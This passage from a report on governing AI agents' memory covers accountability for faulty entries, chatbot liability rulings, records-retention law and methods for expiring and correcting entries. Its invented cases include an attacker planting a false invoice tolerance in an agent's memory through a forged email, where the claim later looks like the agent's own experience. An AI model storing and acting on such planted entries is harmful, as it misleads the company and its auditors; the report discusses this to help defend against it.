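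A company can deal with much of this by making one office responsible for the whole chain before anything goes wrong. That fills the vacant roles, though it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. So for memory that people can read, most of the gap comes from roles the company could have filled but didn't. A smaller gap remains when everyone did their job and the agent still caused harm. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are no one's fault, for example through insurance.

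### Who could be answerable, and for what

An employee who gives an agent a fact is responsible for doing so honestly and with reasonable care. A clerk who carelessly told the agent EUR 2,500 would share responsibility for what followed, but one who told it the truth isn't responsible for a later change, especially if only finance can edit the store. Companies also rely on staff to correct agents mid-task, and people will probably stop doing so if they risk blame for every correction the agent saves.

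An approver takes on more responsibility, because approval tells everyone else that the entry is fit to use. That responsibility should cover whatever a proper check would have revealed, such as a wrong figure or a missing condition, but it can't cover a derived entry that consolidation produces a month later without anyone's approval. Approvers may also be unable to foresee the consequences of an entry. Kirchdorfer and colleagues point out that a change by one part of an organization may affect agents that work in another. For example, a procurement expert could approve a sensible rule about matching invoices without knowing what the payment agent will do with it.

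The vendor of the memory software controls how it stores, merges and retrieves entries, and should answer for faults in those steps. The model's developer influences what the model will save. Models differed widely in what they saved in the tests of sleeper memories, so developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. But neither company can know when a customer changes its own rules, such as by lowering its invoice limit on 1 March.

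An attacker who plants an entry in an agent's memory deserves most of the blame for it, but the company may never identify the attacker. Blaming the attacker also doesn't give the company anyone to review entries or explain them to auditors.

When nobody else holds a role, it seems fair for the organization that deployed the agent to hold it. The organization chose the agent, connected it to company documents and gave it permission to make payments. It also benefits from the agent's work, and only it can appoint owners and pay for their time.

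### Three cases

All three cases are invented, and the first assumes a memory store older than any that researchers have studied. In it, a purchasing manager wrote "accept up to EUR 400 over the order from supplier K" and left the company three years ago. In the second, a vendor updates its consolidation software, which then merges a EUR 250 limit for preferred suppliers and a EUR 50 limit for others into "accept deviations below EUR 250". In the third, a forged email leads the agent to save a EUR 250 tolerance for supplier L.

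| Role | Departed author | Vendor update | Planted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused it | The former manager | The vendor's new software, using the company's entries | The attacker, through the agent |
| Owns it | Nobody, if the entry names the manager instead of the office | Nobody, unless ownership carries over from the two old entries | Nobody, if the agent saved it without approval |
| Can correct it | The manager's successor, after checking the contract | The company, if it still has the old entries | Purchasing, after calling the supplier |
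| Must explain it | The head of purchasing | The vendor to the company, and the company to everyone else | The company |
| Bears the loss first | The company | The company, with a possible claim against the vendor | The company, with a possible claim against the attacker |

With full provenance, the successor in the first case would know who agreed to the exception and when, but perhaps not why. The manager may have agreed to it during a shortage that ended long ago. If neither the entry nor the contract gives a reason, the safest course is to retire the exception, so that it no longer guides decisions, and send supplier K's price differences to a specialist. The supplier may then wait longer to be paid.

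Vendors change how memory works. *What should AI forget?* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, Claude began to share memory between its chat and Cowork products, present what it remembered as topics that users can edit, and protect sensitive topics by default. These changes may well be improvements, but the paper argues that a policy on AI memory shouldn't depend on users learning each provider's latest interface.

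After such an update, a company can find the altered entries only if each derived entry lists its sources and the software version that made it. *Always-On Agents* found that vendors' public controls usually only let users edit memory or switch it off, and rarely show where derived memories came from. The survey used public documentation, so vendors may have better internal tools. A customer should ask for contract terms that provide advance notice of changes to consolidation and a chance to try them on a copy of its memory store.

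When an outsider plants an entry in an agent's memory, the first difficulty is detecting the outsider's involvement. Lin and colleagues observe that an outside claim can reappear as the agent's own experience, so an investigator might attribute the entry to a mistake by the agent and look no further. The agent did help cause the entry, but it can't pay damages or hold an office.

One rule would supply the missing owner in all three cases. The office responsible for a subject would own every entry about it, no matter who or what wrote the entry. Finance would then own every entry about price tolerances, including those an agent saved on its own. Software would have to identify each entry's subject, and the tags in the SAP Signavio design could help with that.

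### What courts and legislatures have decided

Two recent decisions concern chatbots that gave customers false information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Another page on the website ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal found that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website" and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

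The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, a company can hardly expect a supplier to notice that the company's agent is using a stale entry. Because Air Canada did not say what the correct fare was, the tribunal also inferred that the airline had no evidence to dispute Moffatt's figure. A company that can't produce the memory behind a disputed decision might face a similar inference, though this case did not involve a memory store.

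In the German case, the company made a more developed defense. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had a chatbot that falsely described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and has published the judgment that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave after a hearing on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts. Both sides agreed that these texts contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications, so the error seems to have arisen inside the system, as it does when consolidation drops a condition.

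The court still treated the answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. It reasoned that the company set the chatbot's limits and had shown its control by having the chatbot reprogrammed after the complaint to stop making the claim. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias's second premise, since the court didn't require control over the particular answer. The reasoning is not entirely convincing, because being able to fix an error after a complaint doesn't prove the company could have prevented it. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

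The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), reads the two decisions as a possible trend toward strict liability (liability without fault) for what companies' chatbots say on the companies' own websites. The firm knew of no similar decision by a US court. "Strict" seems too strong for *Moffatt*, where liability was based on a lack of reasonable care, although the tribunal hardly discussed what that would have involved. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that a company shouldn't be able to choose which of its AI's statements to honor. Neither decision settles who pays when an agent misleads the company that runs it, as with the overpaid invoice.

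California has legislated on part of the gap argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't claim in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else shares the fault. A vendor could therefore cite a customer's failure to review its memory entries, and the customer could cite the vendor's update.

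Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. A company that runs an agent on its own files is normally the controller, and the vendor that hosts its memory store is a processor. The controller must keep personal data accurate and correct it when the person concerned rightly asks. If the vendor uses the entries for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. The GDPR covers only personal data, such as the name of plant B's specialist, so it makes no one responsible for many other entries, such as a EUR 250 limit.

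The EU AI Act places duties on *deployers*, the organizations that use an AI system in their work. If the system is high-risk, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring and managing staff, but not checking invoices. The Act adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A company with a personnel agent should check the timetable in force before relying on either date.

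### Three ways to assign responsibility

Kirchdorfer and colleagues divide the memory by subject and give each subject a named owner. For example, procurement might own the rules on matching invoices, finance those on payment, compliance the regulatory constraints, and local managers the exceptions for their own subsidiaries. Permission to read a rule doesn't include permission to change it, and an expert has to approve each change.

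This works well when an author has left, as long as each owner is an office rather than a named person. It is less clear what happens when two owners disagree, for instance when a plant sets a lower limit than the general procedure does. The software should detect the conflict, but a person has to decide which rule prevails. The experiment with purchase requisitions didn't test ownership or approval, and the paper leaves accountability and scale in large organizations to future research.

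**A central governance layer.** Sure (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane*, proposes shared software that applies the same controls to all of a company's AI systems, whichever vendor supplies them. In one of Sure's scenarios, a customer-support agent may use a superseded policy or a memory that a different team wrote, even though the model behaves exactly as instructed. To prevent this, the company keeps a minimum of evidence for each memory:

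- its owner, source and type;
- who had authority to write it and who may access it;
- its retention rule and expiration date;
- its history of corrections and a reference for rolling it back.

With these fields in place, a single search could list every entry without an owner. But a filled field doesn't guarantee that anyone is doing the job, since it could name a manager who left three years ago. Sure also names four likely owners for memory governance (data governance, the AI platform team, privacy and the business owners), which brings back the problem of many hands.

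The timetable is another weakness. Sure recommends starting with a minimum version that doesn't cover memory, and correction procedures come only between days 90 and 180. By then, a busy agent could have saved thousands of entries that nobody owns. Sure presents the design as a reference model and reports no test of it.

**Individual agents keep no lasting memory.** *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write documents together. One drafts, another checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges it without access to them. The agents receive feedback during a project but keep no memory of their own afterwards. A catalogue stores the documents with their projects, verdicts and scores. Later projects can use a finished document only if a user promotes it, so a false claim in a draft can't spread to them unless a person approves the document.

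Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 projects. The checking agent labeled 52% of 733 documents as fabricated. Random labeling would produce about the same split, and no outside experts graded the verdicts, so the split doesn't establish the genuine quality control that Waites infers from it. The label also didn't always mean that a claim was false. The checker rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory, in part because they described real features that the documentation didn't support. It also objected to a claim of "comprehensive provenance tracking" because no explicit chain linked the stored documents.

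There was no comparison with agents that keep their own memory, and a person supervised the work throughout. An invoice agent built this way would also forget a specialist's correction unless someone promoted it, so the company would lose some of the learning it wanted from a long-lived agent.

A company could use all three designs together. Named owners seem the best place to start, because the other two also depend on a person who knows the subject. A central layer can report that an entry has no owner, but someone still has to judge whether the limit is EUR 250 or EUR 100.

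### Can human approvers keep up?

Matthias considered having an expert verify every decision but dismissed the idea because nobody would need a machine that required its own expert. The objection is weaker if the expert reviews memory entries instead. An expert who approves one rule about price differences may settle thousands of invoices, so the workload depends on how many entries the agents propose rather than how many decisions they make.

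That number can still be large. Suppose a company has 50 agents that each propose 100 entries a day, and an expert needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. Most of these entries would be notes on individual cases. If only 100 of the 5,000 are rules, one person could review those in under three and a half hours.

But then software has to pick out the rules. If it misses 5% of them, five rules enter the store unreviewed every working day, or about 1,250 a year. Consolidation can also turn harmless case notes into a rule, so someone has to approve the derived entry too.

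There is little evidence on how well people cope with such queues. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants said that approving access to data by hand "didn't work before, but it certainly doesn't work going forward", though this comment was about access, not the content of memory. Another participant, whose team labels driving data, couldn't check every label and used a model to flag suspicious ones, but the model had learned from labels of the same kind and so had the same blind spots. A company that lets a model pre-approve memory entries takes the same risk, because the model may accept a forged rule that the agent has already accepted.

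Waites directed roughly 500 projects in under two months, or about ten a day, but doesn't report how many hours this took. Which decisions need human approval and how to organize approval at scale are still open questions, according to Tzitzikas and colleagues.

A company can test how well its approvers catch mistakes by planting known errors, such as a limit with its condition left out, in the queue of proposed changes and measuring the share that gets approved. If that share rises as the queue grows, the company should require approval for fewer entries or give the approvers more time.

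## When agent memory must be kept and when it must be destroyed

Once finance has corrected the invoice limit to EUR 100, somebody has to decide what to do with the old entry. The auditor needs it to explain the payment of 10 March, but the agent may make another wrong payment if it can still retrieve the entry. If the entry also names the specialist who approved an earlier exception, that person may have a legal right to have their name removed. Records managers faced this kind of conflict long before companies had AI agents, and they begin by asking whether the information is a record.

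### What makes information a record

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, defines a record by its purpose. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition, a record is information that a person or organization creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset", to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. The standard applies regardless of structure or form (ISO, 2016), so a text file in an agent's memory store can be a record.

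A record includes its text, its context (who created it, and in which process) and its structure (the software and format). It needs four qualities to be trusted, and an agent's memory can fall short on each.

| Quality | What it means | How a memory entry can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The stated author created it at the stated time | The store lists the agent as the source of a supplier's claim |
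| Reliability | It gives a full and accurate account of the facts | A summary drops the words "supplier reports" |
| Integrity | It is complete and unaltered, and any authorized additions are traceable | Consolidation overwrites the entry |
| Usability | People can find it promptly, with its links to related records | A search for the supplier misses the approval |

An organization often has to maintain these qualities for as long as it keeps the record, which may be longer than it keeps the software. A company that changes memory vendors would have to move each entry's history along with its text.

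A record can be sound even if the rule in it is out of date. If the store held the entry "Limit is EUR 250" on 10 March, that entry is good evidence of the information available to the agent that day.

A retention schedule states how long an organization keeps each class of record and what happens to it afterwards. *Authorized disposal* means destroying records only under such a schedule. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2025) recommends setting the retention rule for a whole container, such as a shared site or an email account, when a team first receives it. At the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, an official who wants a new site describes its purpose and value on a form, and software applies a retention label to everything in the site. A company could likewise give each store of agent memory its own retention rule. Consolidation would complicate this, because a derived entry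 might combine case notes due for deletion in a year with a company rule kept for ten years.

Letting software decide what to delete can destroy records worth keeping. The UK guidance suggests that fewer than 1% of the items an AI tool marks as worthless should turn out to have historic value. In 2022, the Cabinet Office used an automated tool to review over 5 million old items and delete over 1.5 million of them. Even at the 1% target, that many deletions could include 15,000 items of historic value.

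A *legal hold* overrides the schedule. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal court in New York held that a party that reasonably anticipates a lawsuit must suspend its routine destruction of documents and preserve the relevant ones. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to extend their holds to AI prompts, outputs and activity logs, and to switch off automatic deletion. That may not be enough for agent memory, which also loses information when the agent overwrites a fact or merges two entries. The company would probably have to pause consolidation or copy the store before each consolidation.

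### The US National Archives guidance

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) approves the schedules under which US federal agencies destroy records. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026 as AC 11.2026, explains when material from AI systems falls under those schedules. By law, information that an agency makes or receives is a record only if the agency preserves it, or should, as evidence of its activities or for the information it contains. NARA concludes that using an AI platform does not by itself create federal records. The opposite rule would have produced an enormous number of records, since government-wide deals for AI tools had over 3.4 million users in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

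What matters is what the agency does with the material. NARA lists six considerations:

- whether the agency used it in official business;
- whether it relied on it in making a decision;
- whether staff circulated it;
- whether the agency integrated it into its systems;
- whether the agency controlled it;
- whether a business or legal need requires the agency to keep it.

These are examples, with no set number that makes something a record, and each agency has the main responsibility for judging its own material.

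Two of NARA's scenarios show that whether an AI log is a record depends heavily on how it is used. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform some early research questions and leaves logging on in case she needs them again. Her assignment changes, and she never uses or shares the answers. The log is probably not a record. In the second, an agency routinely logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and extracts that person's log for an investigation. The extracted log is now a record, although the software produced both logs in the same way.

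An agency may discard non-records freely, but it needs an approved schedule to destroy a record. One of NARA's general schedules, GRS 5.2, lets agencies destroy two kinds of record quickly. A *transitory* record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, and the agency may destroy it when it is no longer useful. An *intermediary* record is one that the agency uses to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later record exists. The schedule for most other AI material depends on what the AI produced, so an email that a model drafted falls under the schedule for emails.

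### Four kinds of memory entry

The guidance discusses prompts, outputs and audit trails but not agent memory, so applying it to memory entries is an inference. It also covers only federal agencies, so this example assumes that one of them runs the invoice agent.

An agent might write itself a reminder: "Check supplier K's arithmetic, its last two totals were wrong." If an employee wrote this and never shared or relied on it, NARA would treat it as a personal file. But an agent saves notes for later sessions to act on, not for its personal convenience. If no session ever retrieves the note, it is probably not a record, much like a search result that nobody used. If the agent holds back a payment because of the note, the agency has relied on it in a decision.

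The note can therefore become a record long after the agent wrote it, and an agency that doesn't log retrievals won't know when this happens. Even with a log, the agency can't be sure that the agent used the note, because Xu and colleagues found that coding agents didn't use most of the relevant entries they received. The cautious course is to treat any note that reached the model before an official action as a record.

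The shared rule "Accept deviations below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers", in a store that fifty agents read, meets nearly all of NARA's considerations. The agents act on this entry, and from 1 to 20 March it differed from the official procedure, so only the entry could show which limit they applied. This is a reason not to treat it as a duplicate preserved only for convenience, which the Federal Records Act excludes, even if the agency regards the procedure as the record. The entry probably can't count as transitory either, even if the limit changes again within 180 days, because the agency needs it to account for payments.

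Suppose that the agent condenses a month of conversations into one entry and the software deletes the conversations. If they were only raw material for the summary, they look like intermediary records, which the agency may destroy once the summary exists. But a conversation in which a specialist approves a EUR 140 difference is itself evidence of a decision, so it seems wrong to delete it as raw material.

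The summary is authentic, since the agent did write it on the date shown, and it is good evidence of the information available to later sessions. But because nobody can compare it with the original, it is poor evidence of what the specialist said. The agency would do better to identify conversations that contain approvals before they are consolidated than to argue afterwards about what the summary proves.

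NARA lists code and algorithms written by or for an agency as likely records. If an agent writes a script for posting invoices while doing the agency's work, the script fits that description fairly well, although NARA's account of who makes records mentions employees and contractors but not software agents. The commercial product that runs the agent is not a record unless the agency has significantly modified it. The agency could therefore replace the product freely but would need authority to delete what the agent had learned while running on it. If the agent refines the script every week, the agency also has to keep the version that posted a disputed invoice, because overwriting it may destroy a record.

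Vendor-hosted memory is harder to classify. Under the guidance, information that a third-party platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains has not necessarily been received by the agency, unless someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. But a hosted memory store is hardly passive, since the software returns its entries to the agent, which acts on them. An agency that relied on this passage to keep its working rules outside records management would be taking a risk.

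### Duties to erase and duties to keep

Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, writes in the cover memo that the guidance does not set policy on privacy or e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits. These are the two areas where legal duties to keep and to destroy records conflict most.

Besides requiring organizations to keep personal data accurate, the EU's GDPR has two rules that favour deletion. Storage limitation lets an organization keep data that identifies people only as long as the data's purpose requires. The right to erasure lets people demand deletion in certain cases, such as when the organization no longer needs the data.

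Suppose the specialist at plant B leaves the company and asks it to erase their name from the agent's memory. The instruction "Send plant B's invoices to this specialist" is now wrong, so the company has to correct or delete it. The record "This specialist approved a EUR 140 difference on 3 March" is still accurate, and the company may need it to justify a payment. German tax law, for example, requires most companies to keep invoices for eight years from the end of the calendar year. The GDPR lets an organization refuse erasure to the extent that EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or that it needs the data for legal claims.

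When all the duties come from compatible laws, the company can work out one deletion date:

$$D = \max(P, S, H)$$

Here $P$ is the date the company's own purpose ends, $S$ the date any statutory retention period ends, and $H$ the date the last legal hold ends. For an invoice from March 2026, $S$ is the end of 2034. If the supplier sues in 2033 and the case ends in June 2036, the company can delete the invoice then.

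The two records of the specialist's approval can have different deletion dates. The company must keep the copy with the invoice until 2036. If the accounting file already contains the approval, the agent's note about it has no statutory retention period, so the company can delete the note when the specialist leaves. But if the lawsuit is about what the agent remembered, the legal hold also covers the note, and the company must keep it.

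The formula fails when a court in one country orders a company to keep data that another country's law requires it to erase. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US court order does not qualify. A company might rely on the exception for legal claims, but it is doubtful whether that exception covers the conversations of millions of people unconnected to the case.

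### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI faced this problem in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against it and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the product reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the preservation of all logs but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. In an *Order* (2025) of 13 May, Wang told it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

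OpenAI objected that it still held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. Wang refused to reconsider in a second *Order* (2025) three days later and returned to a hypothetical from January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. The remaining logs would then underrepresent the conduct at issue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they may have been infringing copyright.

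The same reasoning could apply to an agent's memory, though this case concerned chat logs and its courts did not consider memory stores. Agents discard entries selectively. If an invoice agent prunes failed attempts and merges exceptions into general rules, the remaining entries will make its conduct look more regular than it was.

**How OpenAI complied.** OpenAI (2025) formally objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it stored the data separately, limited access to a small legal and security team, and allowed its use only for legal obligations. Users could no longer see chats they had deleted, but OpenAI kept them. In the terms used for memory entries, OpenAI had retired the chats without deleting them.

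The order covered consumer accounts and most use of OpenAI's API, but not the Enterprise and Edu products. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their data. A company that ran its agents without storing data would have no evidence to defend itself with, and it may have a legal duty to keep some of the material.

When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not align with its privacy standards.

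The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's blanket duty to preserve data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The document gives no reason for the exception, but the GDPR or a similar law applies in all of these places. Despite the exception, OpenAI must still preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the requests came from.

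The agreement also left in place each side's duties under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. That rule applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to cure the harm. The court may also tell a jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it.

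The dispute then moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million anonymized logs in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered 88 million more and put off deciding whether to penalize OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July, the newspapers and other publishers in the case asked for sanctions again. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace over a million of the 20 million sampled conversations as a result. They also dispute OpenAI's earlier statement that it could not identify conversations containing their articles. OpenAI answered that they were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In *Reporting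 the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI alleges that The Times secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court had apparently not ruled on the sanctions request by November. The central question of whether training on copyrighted work is lawful was also still undecided, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

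Whoever is right, the dispute suggests that a company should make its agents' memory searchable before it has to search it. If OpenAI really couldn't separate the relevant chats, it had few options between keeping everything and losing evidence. A company that tags memory entries by supplier and subject could limit a hold to entries about the supplier that is suing it and keep deleting the rest on schedule.

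### Whether a changing memory can be a record

Agent memory can arguably meet the definition of a record. If an organization acts on an entry and may later have to justify the action, the entry is evidence of its business, whatever software holds it. The New Zealand government advises its agencies that using AI does not change what counts as a public record. Treating the EUR 250 entry as a record would also keep it from disappearing in a routine clean-up a week before the audit, because records management would require a schedule and an authorized decision before anyone deleted it.

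The objection is that a record must stay fixed, while a working memory has to change. Reed Smith points out that retention schedules assume records are static, identifiable and attributable to a person or department, and that AI output challenges all three assumptions. An agent that couldn't revise its entries would keep paying under the old limit. Keeping every old version where the agent can retrieve it is hardly better, because old versions without dates sharply reduced a model's accuracy in Murshed's test. Keeping everything also conflicts with the storage limitation principle whenever the entries name people.

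This is a good reason not to freeze the store, but it doesn't show that memory can't produce records. Integrity in the ISO sense allows authorized additions as long as they are traceable. A store that closes an old entry and adds a new one, as in the table of limits with four dates, keeps each version intact while the current rule changes. The objection is much stronger against stores that overwrite entries, because overwriting destroys the only copy of the old version.

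A company can also separate the two functions by giving the agent a working layer that it can read and change and keeping records in a layer that it can't alter. Several organizations recommend something close to this. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* notes that AI systems generally lack adequate functions for managing records. Reed Smith advises companies to save final work in designated repositories and generally not to treat AI tools as the official place for records. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, an example policy for companies that run agents, requires tamper-evident audit logs and recommends append-only storage for copies sent to outside systems.

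In the invoice case, the record layer would receive the text of the EUR 250 entry on 10 March, along with the invoice and the payment. On 20 March it would receive the change to EUR 100 and the name of the office that approved it. From then on, the agent would see only EUR 100, while the auditor could see both amounts.

The arrangement is sensible, but somebody has to decide what the record layer receives. If it receives only payments and approved rules, it will miss the private note that turns out to have delayed a payment. If it receives every write, it becomes a permanent copy of the whole memory, including personal data that the company has no reason to keep. A reasonable compromise is to copy the entries in the model's context whenever the agent takes a consequential action, and to let everything else expire after a short default retention period. This would capture some entries that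 did not influence the action, but that seems better than missing one that did.

The separation also doesn't exempt the working layer from a legal hold, which covers relevant information whether or not anyone has classified it as a record. If supplier L sues over a late payment, the company has to preserve the agent's notes about supplier L in both layers, even those it could have discarded the day before.

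Erasure has to reach both layers as well, unless an exception applies to one of them. The UK guidance suggests logging the date of a deletion, the reason for it and the titles of the deleted items. But logging a title such as "Complaint about the specialist at plant B" would preserve part of what the specialist asked the company to erase, so an identification number would be a better choice.

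## Expiring, correcting and deleting memories

A company that has decided which entries to keep and which to destroy still has to carry out the decision in its memory store. There are four operations for this:

- **Expiry** stops agents from relying on an entry after a set time unless somebody confirms it.
- **Retirement on replacement** stops an entry from guiding decisions once a newer one covers the same matter, but keeps it as history.
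- **Deletion** removes an entry and everything from which its content could be recovered.
- **Rollback** finds and repairs the entries and actions that a bad entry caused.

When finance lowered the invoice limit, the EUR 250 entry needed to be retired. If finance had forgotten to announce the change, expiry might have caught the entry. Deleting it would have destroyed the auditor's evidence. Only rollback deals with the payments agents had already made.

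*Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have paid much more attention to how agents gather and retrieve memories than to how agents discard them. It calls rollback the rarest capability.

### How long an entry can go unchecked

Suppose that rules on price tolerances change every two years on average, and that a change is equally likely at any time. The share of these rules that have gone stale $t$ years after somebody last checked them is

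$$1 - e^{-t/2}$$

This gives 22% after six months and 39% after a year. Under this assumption, only the time since the last check matters, not the rule's age. A ten-year-old rule that finance confirmed last week is as safe as one that finance wrote last week. A store should therefore record when each rule was last checked, as well as when it took effect and when it entered the store.

The right review period for a class of entries depends on how often they change. If entries change every $\tau$ years on average, and a company wants at most 10% of them to be stale when a review comes due, it has to review them every $-\tau \ln 0.9$ years, or about a tenth of $\tau$. The averages in this table are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past changes.

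| Class of entry | Average time between changes | Review every | Stale after a year without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers for an absent specialist | 3 months | 10 days | 98% |
| Price tolerances | 2 years | 11 weeks | 39% |
| Medical equipment goes to compliance | 10 years | 13 months | 10% |

Reviewing every entry once a year would suit the rule on medical equipment but be useless for the list of stand-ins. If a contract ends on a known date, or a tax rate can change only on 1 January, the company should set the entry to expire on that date instead of relying on an average.

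Expiry shouldn't remove entries automatically. After a year, 61% of the tolerance rules still hold, so automatic removal would lose more valid rules than stale ones. The agent could instead send affected invoices to a specialist until the owner confirms the rule. Confirming rules takes time, since reviewing a full store of 2,000 tolerance rules every 11 weeks means checking about 36 each working day.

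Some systems delete memories based on use instead of age. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines deleting entries that agents rarely retrieve and entries that have rarely helped. This keeps a store small, but both measures can fail on company rules. The rule on medical equipment could be deleted because agents seldom retrieve it. The old EUR 250 limit could remain because agents retrieve it constantly and it appears to help every time a payment goes through.

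Other systems let entries fade. In *FadeMem* (2026), a new entry weakens an older one that it contradicts, and weakens it more the further apart their dates are. If the system is set to reach its full effect at a gap of 30 days, where the older entry keeps 37% of its strength, an entry corrected the next day keeps 97%. Quick corrections therefore weaken a mistaken entry the least. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of forgetting leaves some form of the entry in storage, so it can't meet a duty to erase.

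A third option is to look for signs that an entry is wrong. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a platform for scientific agents that proposes retiring an entry that names a tool that no longer exists, contradicts another entry, or applies to work that no longer comes up. A person has to confirm each proposal. The team had measured a different design, in which a curator decided what to admit to memory. Across 24 projects, nobody used that design's retirement function, and 47% of 800 candidate entries were never processed. The team has not published figures on whether people keep up with the platform's proposals.

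### Correcting entries when new information arrives

A store can compare each new statement with its existing entries at the write step, so that agents don't keep acting on an old entry until a review finds the change. Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to do this. When a session ends, a model extracts anything that may have changed and looks for older entries that the change could affect, including entries on other subjects. It then labels each older entry keep, stale, replace or unknown. "Unknown" covers the case where plant B has closed, so the old contact is wrong, but nobody has named a new one. When a question arrives, the answering model may treat only active entries as current.

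With GPT-4o-mini as the model, this raised the overall score on the STALE benchmark of outdated memories from 8.7% to 68.0%.

| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini alone: same attribute / propagated | With CUPMEM: same attribute / propagated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | 30% / 9.5% | 91% / 89% |
| Question that presupposes the old fact | 0% / 0% | 78% / 75% |
| Open request that the new fact should shape | 11% / 1.5% | 32% / 43% |

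The gain on presupposing questions is the most impressive, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 30% and 14% on them. But Gemini did better than CUPMEM on open requests, with 71% and 55%. An invoice agent with a memory like CUPMEM's would probably tell a clerk that the EUR 250 limit had ended, but could still draw up next month's payment plan as if it hadn't. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so a stronger one might close part of this gap. The same researchers built the benchmark and the prototype. The prototype sorts entries into predefined categories, so a company would need its own for suppliers, limits and roles.

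Choosing between conflicting memories at write time can also be premature. If two clerks report different limits and neither report has a date or an official source, the store has no basis for retiring either. *MoM* tested this with 140 cases in which two reports placed an object in different locations and a later check settled where it was. Its own memory system stored both reports as contested, while Graphiti usually chose one as soon as the second arrived. After the check, *MoM*'s system answered 97.9% of questions correctly and Graphiti answered 39.3%.

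*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests fixed rules that also preserve disputed information. Compared with always accepting the latest statement, the rules cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another. However, they also decided fewer cases, which by itself reduces overwrites, and someone still has to settle the undecided ones.

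### Leaving the choice to a fixed rule

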